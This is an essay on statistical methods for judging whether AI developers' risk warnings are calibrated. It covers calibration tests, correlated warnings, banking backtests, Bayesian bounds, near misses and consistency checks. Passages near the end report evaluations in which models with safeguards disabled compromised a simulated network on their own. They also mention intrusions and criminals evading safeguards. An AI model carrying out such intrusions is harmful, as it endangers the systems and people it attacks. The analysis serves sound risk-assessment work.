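Real warnings would not all carry the same probability. For example, a developer might have eight resolved warnings that put the chance of harm at 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. If none of the harms occurred, a critic might call the developer an alarmist with a record of zero out of eight.

A perfectly calibrated developer should expect 1.2 harms, the sum of the eight probabilities. It would see no harm 26% of the time, which is the product of the chances that each harm would not occur (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 × 0.75 × 0.70). It would see exactly one harm 40% of the time, two 25% of the time and three or more 10% of the time.

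No outcome of these eight warnings could have shown at the 5% level that the developer exaggerates, because even zero harms, the lowest possible count, was quite likely if its warnings were well calibrated. Four or more harms would have been good evidence that the developer understated the danger, since the chance of that many was only 1.7%. Small records of unlikely harms can therefore reveal understatement but not exaggeration, which is the accusation people most often make against AI developers. If the developer repeatedly issued the same set of eight warnings, it would take three sets with no harms to show exaggeration at the 5% level, because good calibration would give a 6.8% chance of two such sets in a row and a 1.8% chance of three.

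### A test for mixed probabilities

The statistician David Spiegelhalter published a test in 1986 that is based on the Brier score and allows every forecast to have a different probability. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) explains that the score splits into two parts. One depends only on the forecasts. The other averages zero if they are well calibrated, so a large value in either direction is a sign of miscalibration. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) gives the resulting formula, in which *p* is each stated probability and *x* is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it did not:

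*z* = Σ(*x* − *p*)(1 − 2*p*) / √(Σ(1 − 2*p*)²*p*(1 − *p*))

A calibrated developer would expect an average Brier score of 0.12 on the eight warnings. With no harms, the score is 0.03. A low score is normally good, but one below the expected score hints that the developer's probabilities were too high. The score is 0.09 below expectation and its standard deviation under calibration is about 0.078, so *z* is −1.15. A critic testing only for exaggeration would need a *z* of −1.645 or lower to reject calibration at the 5% level.

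The verdict is right, but the test makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If *z* followed the bell curve that the test assumes, a calibrated developer would score −1.15 or lower about 12.5% of the time. The exact figure is the 26% worked out above, because only a record with no harms scores that low. Other familiar tests have similar problems. Ebrahim (2026), in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms*, explains that the classic chi-square test needs many observations in each group and is unreliable when nearly every case has its own probability. Of the eight warnings here, two are at 5%, two are at 10%, and the other four each have their own probability.

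Spiegelhalter's test can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a developer says 5% when the true chance is 15%, and equally often says 25% when the true chance is 7%. Both errors are serious, but they offset each other, so the formula's numerator is zero on average. Eight outcomes are too few for any method to find such a pattern. Even very large samples can be too small to reveal subtle errors. In a simulation in *Universal Inference for Testing Calibration and Specification of Mean Estimates* (2025), a standard test detected a small miscalibration only about 60% of the time with 50,000 observations.

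### Warnings that share an assumption

All these calculations assume that the warnings are independent, but warnings about AI seldom are. A developer may warn about ten successive models using the same tests, the same staff and the same theory of how criminals would behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten warnings are likely to be wrong.

The *effective sample size* is the number of independent observations that a set of correlated ones is worth. If every pair of outcomes among *n* warnings has a correlation of *r*, the effective sample size is

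*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Twenty warnings with a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to about three independent ones (20 divided by 6.7). Issuing more hardly helps, because the equivalent number never exceeds 1/*r*, however large *n* becomes. With the same correlation, even a thousand warnings are equivalent to no more than 3.3 independent ones.

For example, suppose a developer gives a 10% chance of a serious cyberattack for each of 20 models, and every warning depends on criminals being able to turn the models' hacking skills into working attacks. Suppose also that there is a 27% chance that criminals can do this. If they can, each model has a 37% chance of leading to an attack, and otherwise no attacks happen. Each warning's 10% is then correct (27% of 37%), and the correlation between outcomes is 0.3. There is a 73% chance that none of the 20 models leads to an attack, compared with 12%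 if the outcomes were independent. With three independent 10% warnings, the chance of no attacks is also 73%, so the formula's answer of about three is a very good guide in this case.

It is only a rough guide in general, because warnings can depend on one another in other ways. If the shared risk varies smoothly between low and high rather than being all or nothing, a correlation of 0.3 gives 20 non-events about 55% of the time. Either way, a critic who treated the warnings as independent would greatly overestimate how much a record without attacks shows. Supporters of the developer could make the same mistake after a bad year. If the assumption in the example is true, about seven of the 20 models will lead to attacks, but those attacks should count as closer to one successful prediction than to seven.

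Many forecasts can be about only a few events. In the tournament described in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about only 199 events. Similarly, the cyberattack letter that more than 100 companies signed should count as one warning in any assessment of whether the industry's warnings come true.

Calibration is also harder to assess when warnings cover overlapping periods. *Uniform reliability tests for forecasting systems with small lead time* (Bröcker, 2020) develops a test for forecasts that each resolve before the next one is due, such as daily forecasts of the next day's rain. The forecaster can then learn from every earlier result, which simplifies the statistics. A developer that issues a three-year warning every six months will have several open at once, and one unexpected event could affect them all. Bröcker expects a rigorous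 test of overlapping forecasts to need further assumptions about how they depend on one another.

Nobody knows how correlated AI developers' warnings are, and no developer has a long enough record to estimate it. A reviewer can still group the warnings by their assumptions and count the groups. If 20 warnings rest on four distinct theories of harm, four is a more sensible starting estimate of the effective sample size than 20.

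### What forecasters manage elsewhere

Calibration is hard to assess even in fields with far more data. Nikos Bosse, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, simulated contests between a perfect forecaster, who always knew the true probability, and others whose forecasts contained random errors. The true probabilities were spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and Bosse repeated each contest 1,000 times. With 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard test found a significant difference less than half the time. In contests of 50 questions, the forecaster with the largest errors beat the perfect one about 8% of the time. A forecaster with errors half that size, averaging 6.5 percentage points, won about 24% of the time.

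A difference between forecasters that 100 questions cannot detect can still matter in warnings about disasters. Whether a risk is 5% or 10% can decide whether a precaution is worth taking, yet detecting that difference takes about 180 warnings. One reader suggested that if 100 questions cannot distinguish two forecasters, perhaps the difference between them is too small to matter, which may be true of a contest for prizes.

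Banks come closer to having enough data, because their risk models in effect produce a 1% warning every trading day. Each model is used to estimate a loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, and regulators count the days on which it does, which are called exceptions. The rules date from the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Regulators apply them to about 250 trading days at a time, over which an accurate model should produce two or three exceptions.

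The result is still quite uncertain, as figures in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* show. Rejecting every model with five or more exceptions would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 43.9% of models that have exceptions twice as often as they should. No single cut-off makes both errors rare, so the committee uses three zones. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the green zone, and a bank with ten or more is in the red. Between five and nine, the result is ambiguous, and supervisors should encourage the bank to present more information about its model before they act. The committee admits that its test has limited power, but prefers it to relying on judgment alone.

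An AI developer's record is likely to stay in such a middle zone for many years, and the committee's response to ambiguity would suit it well. A reviewer who can't tell from the outcomes whether a developer exaggerates can ask for the evidence behind its warnings. But the bank rules are designed to catch only models that understate risk, so a bank with no exceptions gets the same treatment as a bank with four. An accurate model has an 8.1% chance of producing no exceptions in 250 daily forecasts, so even a record with none would not quite show at the 5% level that the bank's 1% probability was too high.

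### Who has to prove what?

A test that fails to reject a developer's probabilities does not prove them right. If none of eight warnings comes true, that result is consistent both with perfect calibration and with exaggerating every risk tenfold. In *Are Experts Well-Calibrated?*, Dharmarathne, Hanea and Robinson (2022) therefore start from the opposite assumption, that an expert is badly calibrated, and drop it only if the evidence shows that the expert's true rate is within five percentage points of the stated one.

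The stricter test has been applied to experts who give a range for an unknown quantity and say they are 90% sure that the true value lies inside it. Statistically, a value outside such a range is like a 10% warning that comes true. Experts have limited time, so they usually answer only 10 to 30 test questions. The simplest version of the test cannot certify anyone who answers fewer than about 100, and a perfectly calibrated expert who answers exactly 100 would pass only about one time in eight. In one group of 21 experts on nuclear waste disposal, the best had 14 of 16 true values inside the stated ranges, or 87.5% against a target of 90%, but the test still did not count this expert as well calibrated.

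With eight resolved warnings, the starting presumption therefore determines the result. A developer cannot fail for exaggerating if good calibration is presumed, and cannot pass if bad calibration is presumed.

### An intelligence unit with 1,514 forecasts

Forecasters can build a record long enough to be useful. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) assessed about six years of reports by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. In internal versions, the analysts rated the probability of their forecasts on nine levels between 0 and 10 out of 10. The 1,514 forecasts averaged about 170 per level.

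The researchers had to discard much of what the analysts wrote to get a set of forecasts they could score. The reports contained 3,881 judgments, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. Of those, 1,943 had a numerical probability, and 1,562 of these had an outcome clear enough to score. A few more were dropped for other reasons. Amodei's 2023 Senate warning would have failed all three tests, because it was conditional, gave no numerical probability and had an unclear outcome.

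The analysts did well. Their forecasts were on the correct side of 50% in 94% of cases, and the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 12.7 percentage points. Most of that gap came from excessive caution, as likely events happened more often than they had forecast and unlikely ones less often. The correction that best fitted all the forecasts would change a stated 10% to about 1%, and applying it cut the typical gap to 4.2 points. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, scored 2,013 forecasts and again found very good calibration but too little confidence.

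The analysts were more cautious on topics that mattered more to policymakers. If AI developers behave similarly, their 10% warnings about grave harms may come true much less than 10% of the time even when they judge the dangers competently. But Mandel and Barnes advise other intelligence organisations to study their own forecasts before copying the correction, and they warn against basing a correction on a small set of forecasts. A critic who assumed that every developer's 10% means 1% would be ignoring that advice.

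### Why good calibration does not show skill

A developer could be perfectly calibrated and still be no help. If one in ten of the harms people worry about happens, a developer can assign each one a 10% probability without testing any models, and its probabilities will match the frequencies. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* makes the same point about programs that sort items into two classes. If 60% of the items belong to the first class, a program that gives every item a 60% chance of belonging to it is perfectly calibrated without having examined any of them.

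Such a developer lacks *discrimination*, the ability to give higher probabilities to the harms that happen than to those that don't. In the earlier blackout example, ten of the 100 cities lost power. One forecaster gave every city a 10% chance, and another gave 80 cities 5% and the remaining 20 cities 30%. Both were perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecast helps an electricity company decide where to send its engineers.

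Dawid (2018), in *On Individual Risk*, argues that the probability of a single event is relative to the information behind it. A city in the group of 20 can therefore have a 10% chance on the first forecaster's information and a 30% chance on the second's without either forecaster being mistaken, because the second knows more.

The average Brier score can measure how much more. Mandel and Barnes divide it into three parts:

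score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty depends only on how common the events are. For the cities, it is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. Both forecasters have zero miscalibration. Discrimination is zero for the first and 0.01 for the second, so their scores are 0.09 and 0.08. The second forecaster accounted for 0.01 of the 0.09 uncertainty, or 11%. The Canadian analysts accounted for 76%, which is much better evidence of skill than their calibration alone. The best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock accounted for about 20%.

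Adding up probabilities, as in the record of eight warnings, is an even weaker test of skill. It checks only whether the average forecast matches the average outcome, so a developer could pass it while giving its highest probabilities to the safest models. Bröcker notes that forecasts that pass only this check are generally not good enough to base decisions on.

Discrimination also cannot be measured from a record without harms. If all eight warnings end in non-events, the uncertainty is zero because the outcomes do not vary, so forecasts have no variation to explain. The developer may have been right to give one harm a 30% chance and another 5%, or it may have had them the wrong way round, and the outcomes would look the same.

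## What can be concluded from only a handful of warnings?

Eight warnings with no harms are not enough to show at the 5% level that a developer exaggerates, because a calibrated developer would have such a record 26% of the time. But an observer can still calculate how much the record raises or lowers the probability that the developer exaggerates.

### A calibrated developer and an alarmist

Suppose the developer is either calibrated or an alarmist that overstates every risk fivefold. The eight warnings gave probabilities from 5% to 30%, so if it is an alarmist, the true risks run from 1% to 6%, and the chance of seeing no harms is 78% (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.94). If it is calibrated, that chance is 26%. The likelihood ratio is therefore three to one in favour of the developer being an alarmist.

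A single harm would reverse the conclusion. If only the harm given a 20% chance had occurred, the record would have had a probability of 6.5% for a calibrated developer and 3.3% for an alarmist, which favours calibration by two to one.

What an observer should conclude also depends on how likely exaggeration seemed before any of the warnings resolved.

| Chance of an alarmist beforehand | After eight warnings and no harms | After one harm, on the 20% warning |
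|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 5% |
| 25% | 50% | 14% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |
| 75% | 90% | 60% |
| 90% | 96% | 82% |

Suppose a supporter puts the probability that a developer is an alarmist at 10%, and a critic puts it at 90%. They should agree that eight warnings without a harm favour the alarmist explanation by three to one, but they will still disagree about whether the developer is an alarmist. The supporter would need to see four such sets, or 32 warnings without a harm, to reach 90%. Anyone who publishes an assessment of a developer should therefore give results for a range of starting probabilities, so that readers can find their own.

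The starting probability that a company is an alarmist can be based on how it arrived at its warning. It should be lower for the company that spent a month testing its model before warning of a blackout than for the one that picked a round number. With so few outcomes, that difference can easily affect the conclusion more than the outcomes do.

Fivefold exaggeration is only one possibility, so the next table gives the chance of each record if the true risks were some other multiple of the stated ones.

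| True risks | No harms | Only the 20% harm |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the stated ones | 4% | 2.9% |
| As stated | 26% | 6.5% |
| Half | 53% | 5.9% |
| A fifth | 78% | 3.3% |
| A tenth | 89% | 1.8% |

If none of the eight harms occurs, the record favours a calibrated developer over one that halves every risk by six to one. It favours the view that all eight harms were impossible over calibration by only 3.8 to one, so it is better evidence against understatement than for exaggeration. If the 20% harm occurs, the record barely distinguishes a calibrated developer from one that doubles every risk.

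These figures all assume that the warnings are independent. Suppose instead that none of the harms can happen unless criminals learn to turn the models' skills into working attacks, and that everyone gives this a 40% chance. A calibrated developer would then see no harms 60% of the time and a fivefold alarmist 81% of the time, so a record with no harms is only 1.3 times as likely for the alarmist.

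### The highest risk the record allows

An observer who doesn't want to choose between named possibilities can ask how high the true risk might be. Banks have to do this for loans to governments and other very safe borrowers, because a bank that has never seen one of them default cannot assume that none ever will.

Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, look for the highest default rate that would not make the clean record too surprising. If *n* borrowers have not defaulted and the bank wants confidence *γ*, the highest rate is

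1 − (1 − *γ*)^(1/*n*)

If none of 800 borrowers defaults, the upper bound on the default rate is 0.37% at 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of no defaults would be below 5%. The calculation assumes that all the borrowers are equally risky and default independently, but a recession hurts many borrowers at once. When Pluto and Tasche allowed for this with a 12% correlation between the values of the borrowers' assets, the bound rose to 1.31%.

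For eight independent warnings with no harms, the formula gives an upper limit of 31% on the risk, about twice the 15% average that the developer stated. This assumes that all eight warnings were equally risky. If we instead keep the stated probabilities and ask how far the developer could have understated them, the result is similar, with true risks at most about 1.9 times the stated ones. The method sets no lower limit, because a record without harms is compatible with no risk.

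Pluto and Tasche also show what a bank can do if it trusts only its ranking of borrowers. Their example has 800 borrowers in three grades, with 100 in the safest, 400 in the middle and 300 in the riskiest. Because the safest grade is no riskier than the others, the bank can use all 800 clean records to bound that grade's default rate. For the riskiest grade it can use only that grade's 300 records, which raises the bound to 0.99%. If an observer trusts only a developer's ranking of its eight warnings, the bound is 31% for the two safest but 95% for the riskiest, because the riskiest warning's bound rests on one quiet outcome.

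The bound also depends heavily on the confidence level. For eight warnings, it is 8% at 50% confidence and 25% at 90%. Pluto and Tasche favour moderate confidence levels for banks, and accept that the choice is partly a matter of judgment.

Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, tries to avoid that choice. If every default rate from 0% to 100% seems equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after *k* defaults among *n* independent borrowers is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Tasche also shows that a Bayesian who starts with somewhat more weight on high rates would calculate the earlier bounds. With that more cautious starting point, the estimate becomes (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

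For eight warnings without harm, the two estimates are 10% and 11%. Both still depend mostly on the starting assumption, so neither is a measurement of the developer's risks. Someone who thought beforehand that the rate was equally likely to be anything from 0% to 10% would start with an average of 5% and end with 4.3%. An observer with only eight warnings therefore has to defend the starting assumption, which would hardly matter with data on hundreds of borrowers.

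### Checking the record after every warning

A critic who checks a developer's record after each warning and stops as soon as it looks bad will condemn many calibrated developers. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) describes the same problem for a weather forecaster who plans to test a new model after a year but notices a strong bias after six months. An ordinary test is invalid if she stops then, because the results influenced when she stopped. If she waits, the bias may reverse in the second half of the year and cancel out.

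The test works like a series of bets. An observer starts with an imaginary $1 and bets against the forecaster at the odds implied by the forecaster's own probabilities. If those probabilities are right, no betting strategy makes money on average, and the chance that the $1 ever grows to $20 is at most one in 20. The observer can therefore check the total as often as they like and, if it reaches $20, reject the hypothesis that the forecaster is calibrated at the 5% level.

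To test for fivefold exaggeration, the observer can bet as if each 10% warning were a 2% warning. Each quiet outcome multiplies the stake by 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, and each harm multiplies it by 0.02/0.10, or 0.2. A $1 stake passes $20 after 36 quiet warnings in a row. A test fixed in advance would need 29, so being free to look at any time requires seven more warnings. One harm reduces the stake by 80%, and recovering the loss takes 19 quiet warnings. The record of eight warnings would turn $1 into $3, the same three to one as before.

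The observer must choose each bet before the warning resolves, but can change the bet from one warning to the next. An observer who suspects understatement as much as exaggeration can put 50 cents on each. A poor choice of bet makes a bad forecaster harder to catch but does not make a calibrated one more likely to fail.

This test also requires forecasters to learn from earlier outcomes. In the earlier example of 20 models, each warning gave a 10% chance of a cyberattack, but all of them depended on an assumption that had a 27% chance of being true. After five models without an attack, that chance should have fallen to about 3.5%, and the developer should have lowered the sixth warning to 1.3%. A developer that kept giving 10% would deserve to lose the observer's bets. But if the outcomes of the first five warnings were still unknown when it gave the sixth, it had nothing to learn from, and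 multiplying the bets together would be unfair.

### Combining several developers' records

Pooling all developers' warnings into one record helps make up for having so few from each, but opposite errors can cancel out, as they can within a single developer's record. If one developer overstates its risks fivefold and another understates them fivefold, the two together can look calibrated.

Correlation is the other danger, and it matters more in larger pools. In one of Tasche's examples, a bank has had one default among 1,000 borrowers. The estimated default rate is 0.2% if defaults are independent, but 1.7% if the borrowers' assets have a correlation of 18%. With one default among 125 borrowers, the same correlation raises the estimate proportionally less, from 1.6% to 5.4%.

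Adding years can help more. When Pluto and Tasche extended their record of 800 borrowers with no defaults from one year to five, the bound fell from 1.31% to 0.16%. They assumed that economic conditions five years apart are almost unrelated, and warned that simply pooling the years would be misleading because the same borrower would be counted several times.

Combining AI developers' records helps most when the warnings concern different dangers in different years, provided the developers reach their probabilities in similar ways. An observer who combines records should still publish each developer's results separately, so readers can see errors that cancel out in the total.

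### Steps that resolve sooner

Suppose a warner and a sceptic break their forecasts of a major cyberattack this year into three steps, and observers can check the first step early.

| | Warner | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| The model is capable of it | 50% | 10% |
| If so, somebody tries | 40% | 20% |
| If somebody tries, it succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| **Chance of an attack** | **10%** | **1%** |

A year without an attack would favour the sceptic by only 1.1 to one. A test of the model's capability could provide stronger evidence within weeks. A pass would favour the warner's view of the model's capability by five to one, and a failure would favour the sceptic's by 1.8 to one. After a pass, the warner should raise their estimate of the chance of an attack to 20% and the sceptic to 10%, which would narrow the gap between them from a factor of ten to a factor of two.

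OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra, announced in September, has had a test of this kind. The rating means a model can find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance, and Astra was the first model to receive it (Mathrubhumi, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested Astra and a newer version. Both models compromised its hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

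This strongly supports the rating, and it came from outside the company within three months. The newer model could have failed the test, as OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did on every attempt. OpenAI had not rated Sol "Critical", so its ratings matched both models' results.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 runs for the newer model. The bankers' formula works for successes as well as defaults. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 put the model's true success rate on that network at 78% or more, with 95% confidence. They are much weaker evidence of how often the model would succeed on other networks, because all 12 runs were on the same one.

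The test did not check the harm claim. In *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI points out that it had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not reflect how they perform in public use. In the public version, OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The test did not measure how often criminals will get around those safeguards or how much damage they will do if they succeed. A sceptic who agreed with the warner about the model's capability, but thought hardly anyone would try such an attack, would also have no reason to change position because of the results.

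Unless developers name such tests in advance, both they and their critics can also pick out whichever steps suit them.

### Near misses

A year without a disaster may still have come close to one. Woo (2018), in *Stochastic Modeling of Past Volcanic Crises*, treats history as one of many ways events could have gone and proposes estimating how likely the others were.

Woo's main example is the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. By 1990 it had not erupted for about 350 years, and many people thought it was dormant. But it had shown serious unrest in the 1890s, the 1930s and the 1960s, including a magnitude 6.2 earthquake nearby in 1935. If each episode had a one in five chance of becoming an eruption, there was a 49% chance that at least one of the three would. A standard catalogue of the world's volcanoes listed only the eruption of about 1630 and none of the unrest.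 When the volcano erupted in 1995, the losses surprised insurers.

Woo assumes the one-in-five chance for the sake of argument rather than deriving it from a model. Woo calls the conclusion quite robust if experts' estimates range from 10% to 30%, which is fair if the errors in those estimates tend to cancel out. But the combined chance across the three episodes is 27% if the chance was 10% in each, and 66% if it was 30% in each.

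We can try the same method on the four intrusions that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026. If each had a 5% chance of causing serious damage, the chance that at least one would do so was 19%, and a warning that had put it at 10% would look restrained. The same warning would look alarmist if each intrusion had only a 1% chance, which gives a total of 4%. Near misses provide more cases to examine, but someone has to estimate a probability for each, and that person may have a stake in the answer.

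The reason the damage didn't happen also matters. If a safeguard stopped an intrusion, that is partly evidence that the safeguard works, but if the model happened to break into a server that held nothing valuable, the developer was lucky and may not be next time. The count also depends on which incidents are disclosed. Woo cites other volcanologists who suspect that observatories often fail to report unrest that leads to nothing, which distorts estimates of how often unrest leads to an eruption. Similarly, the AI developer that reports every minor incident could look the most dangerous.

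These estimates are most useful if people write them down at the time. In September 2014, Mount Ontake in Japan erupted without much warning and killed at least 58 hikers. Officials had left the alert at its lowest level, mainly because they had recorded far fewer low-frequency earthquakes than before the 2007 eruption, which hurt nobody. No one had estimated how likely an eruption had been in 2007, so officials could compare the earthquakes but not the risks. Woo calculates that keeping hikers away from the crater would have been worthwhile if the chance of an eruption within three months was above about 2.3%. A developer that records its estimate of how badly each incident could have gone would have a better basis for comparison when the next one happens.

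### Do the forecasts fit together?

Some errors in forecasts can be found before the outcome is known. If a developer gives a 10% chance of a blackout by the end of 2027 and a 7% chance of one by the end of 2028, at least one figure must be wrong, because the longer period includes the shorter one. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use such contradictions to examine AI models' forecasts when nobody yet knows the right answers, and the same checks work on people's forecasts.

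| Check | Statements that cannot all be right |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite | A 10% chance of a blackout this year and a 95% chance of a year without one |
| Two wordings of one event | A 10% chance that a city "loses power" and a 4% chance that its "electricity supply fails" |
| A shorter and a longer period | 10% by the end of 2027 and 7% by the end of 2028 |
| Different conditions | 10% without a filter, 2% with it, a 90% chance of keeping the filter, and 8% overall |

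The last contradiction is the hardest to notice and probably the most useful for judging warnings. If a developer puts the risk at 2% with its filter and 10% without it, and expects to keep the filter nine times in ten, its overall estimate should be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. If it announces 8%, it is either exaggerating the overall risk or less sure of the filter than it admits, but this check can't show which.

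*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) treats a forecaster's probabilities as prices and measures how serious a contradiction is by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting at those prices. If a forecaster gives each of two rival parties a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can bet against both and profit whoever wins. The measure gives more weight to contradictions involving forecasts near 0% or 100%, which suits warnings about unlikely harms. Giving an event a 10% chance and its opposite 99% counts as about five times as bad as giving them 50% and 60%.

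Paleka and colleagues then asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They tested language models on questions from forecasting sites and news articles that had resolved in the summer of 2024. The best predictor of accuracy was a check on conditional probabilities, which requires the chance of two events together to equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Models that violated it more had worse Brier scores, with a correlation of 0.92 on one set of questions and 0.71 on the other. The simple check of an event against its opposite predicted accuracy much less well, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36.

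Consistency and accuracy are related partly because more capable models are better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to remove certain contradictions, its accuracy did not reliably improve. They have also published 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028, which will show whether consistency predicts accuracy over several years. Nobody has run a similar study of AI developers' own warnings.

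A forecaster can pass these checks and still be wrong because, as Fluri and colleagues put it, finding no bugs does not mean that there are none. Someone who answers 50% to every question passes several of the checks, and an alarmist with a coherent but mistaken theory of how criminals behave could pass them all.

Warnings that change behaviour are a further problem, and Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't handle them. Suppose a risk would be 10% if nobody mentioned it, and each percentage point in a warning prompts precautions that lower the risk by 0.6 points. If the developer announces 10%, the risk falls to 4% and the warning looks exaggerated. If it announces 4%, people take fewer precautions and the risk is 7.6%. Only a warning of 6.25% would still be right after people had heard it. A developer could honestly give different figures depending on whether it means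 the risk before or after people respond, so warnings that seem to contradict each other may turn out to be consistent once it explains which it meant.

### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Some questions can never be answered by observation, such as whether there would have been a blackout if the company had left out its filter. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes scoring forecasters on such questions by how well they predict one another's forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if every forecaster expects the others to aim for accuracy, each can best predict the others' forecasts by looking for the most accurate answer.

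Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on questions that did have answers. They randomly assigned some forecasters to it and others to ordinary scoring against real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than a control group. This is encouraging, but it covers only questions that resolved soon enough to check. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) nevertheless recommends adding reciprocal scoring to ordinary scoring for dangers where feedback is slow. It also suggests testing whether forecasters can predict how others will rate an explanation or a proposal for reducing the risk.

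The method fails if forecasters share a mistake, because they will predict one another perfectly and all get good scores. They might also settle on an obvious round number instead of working out the answer.

Reciprocal scoring works particularly badly for a developer with secret evidence. Suppose unpublished tests have convinced a company that a harm has a 30% chance, while outsiders who have not seen the tests will say 5%. The company would score best by saying 5%, so the method would penalise the kind of warning that outsiders most need to hear. To avoid this, the company would have to show the other forecasters its tests first, under a promise of secrecy if the details are dangerous, and then let them forecast separately.
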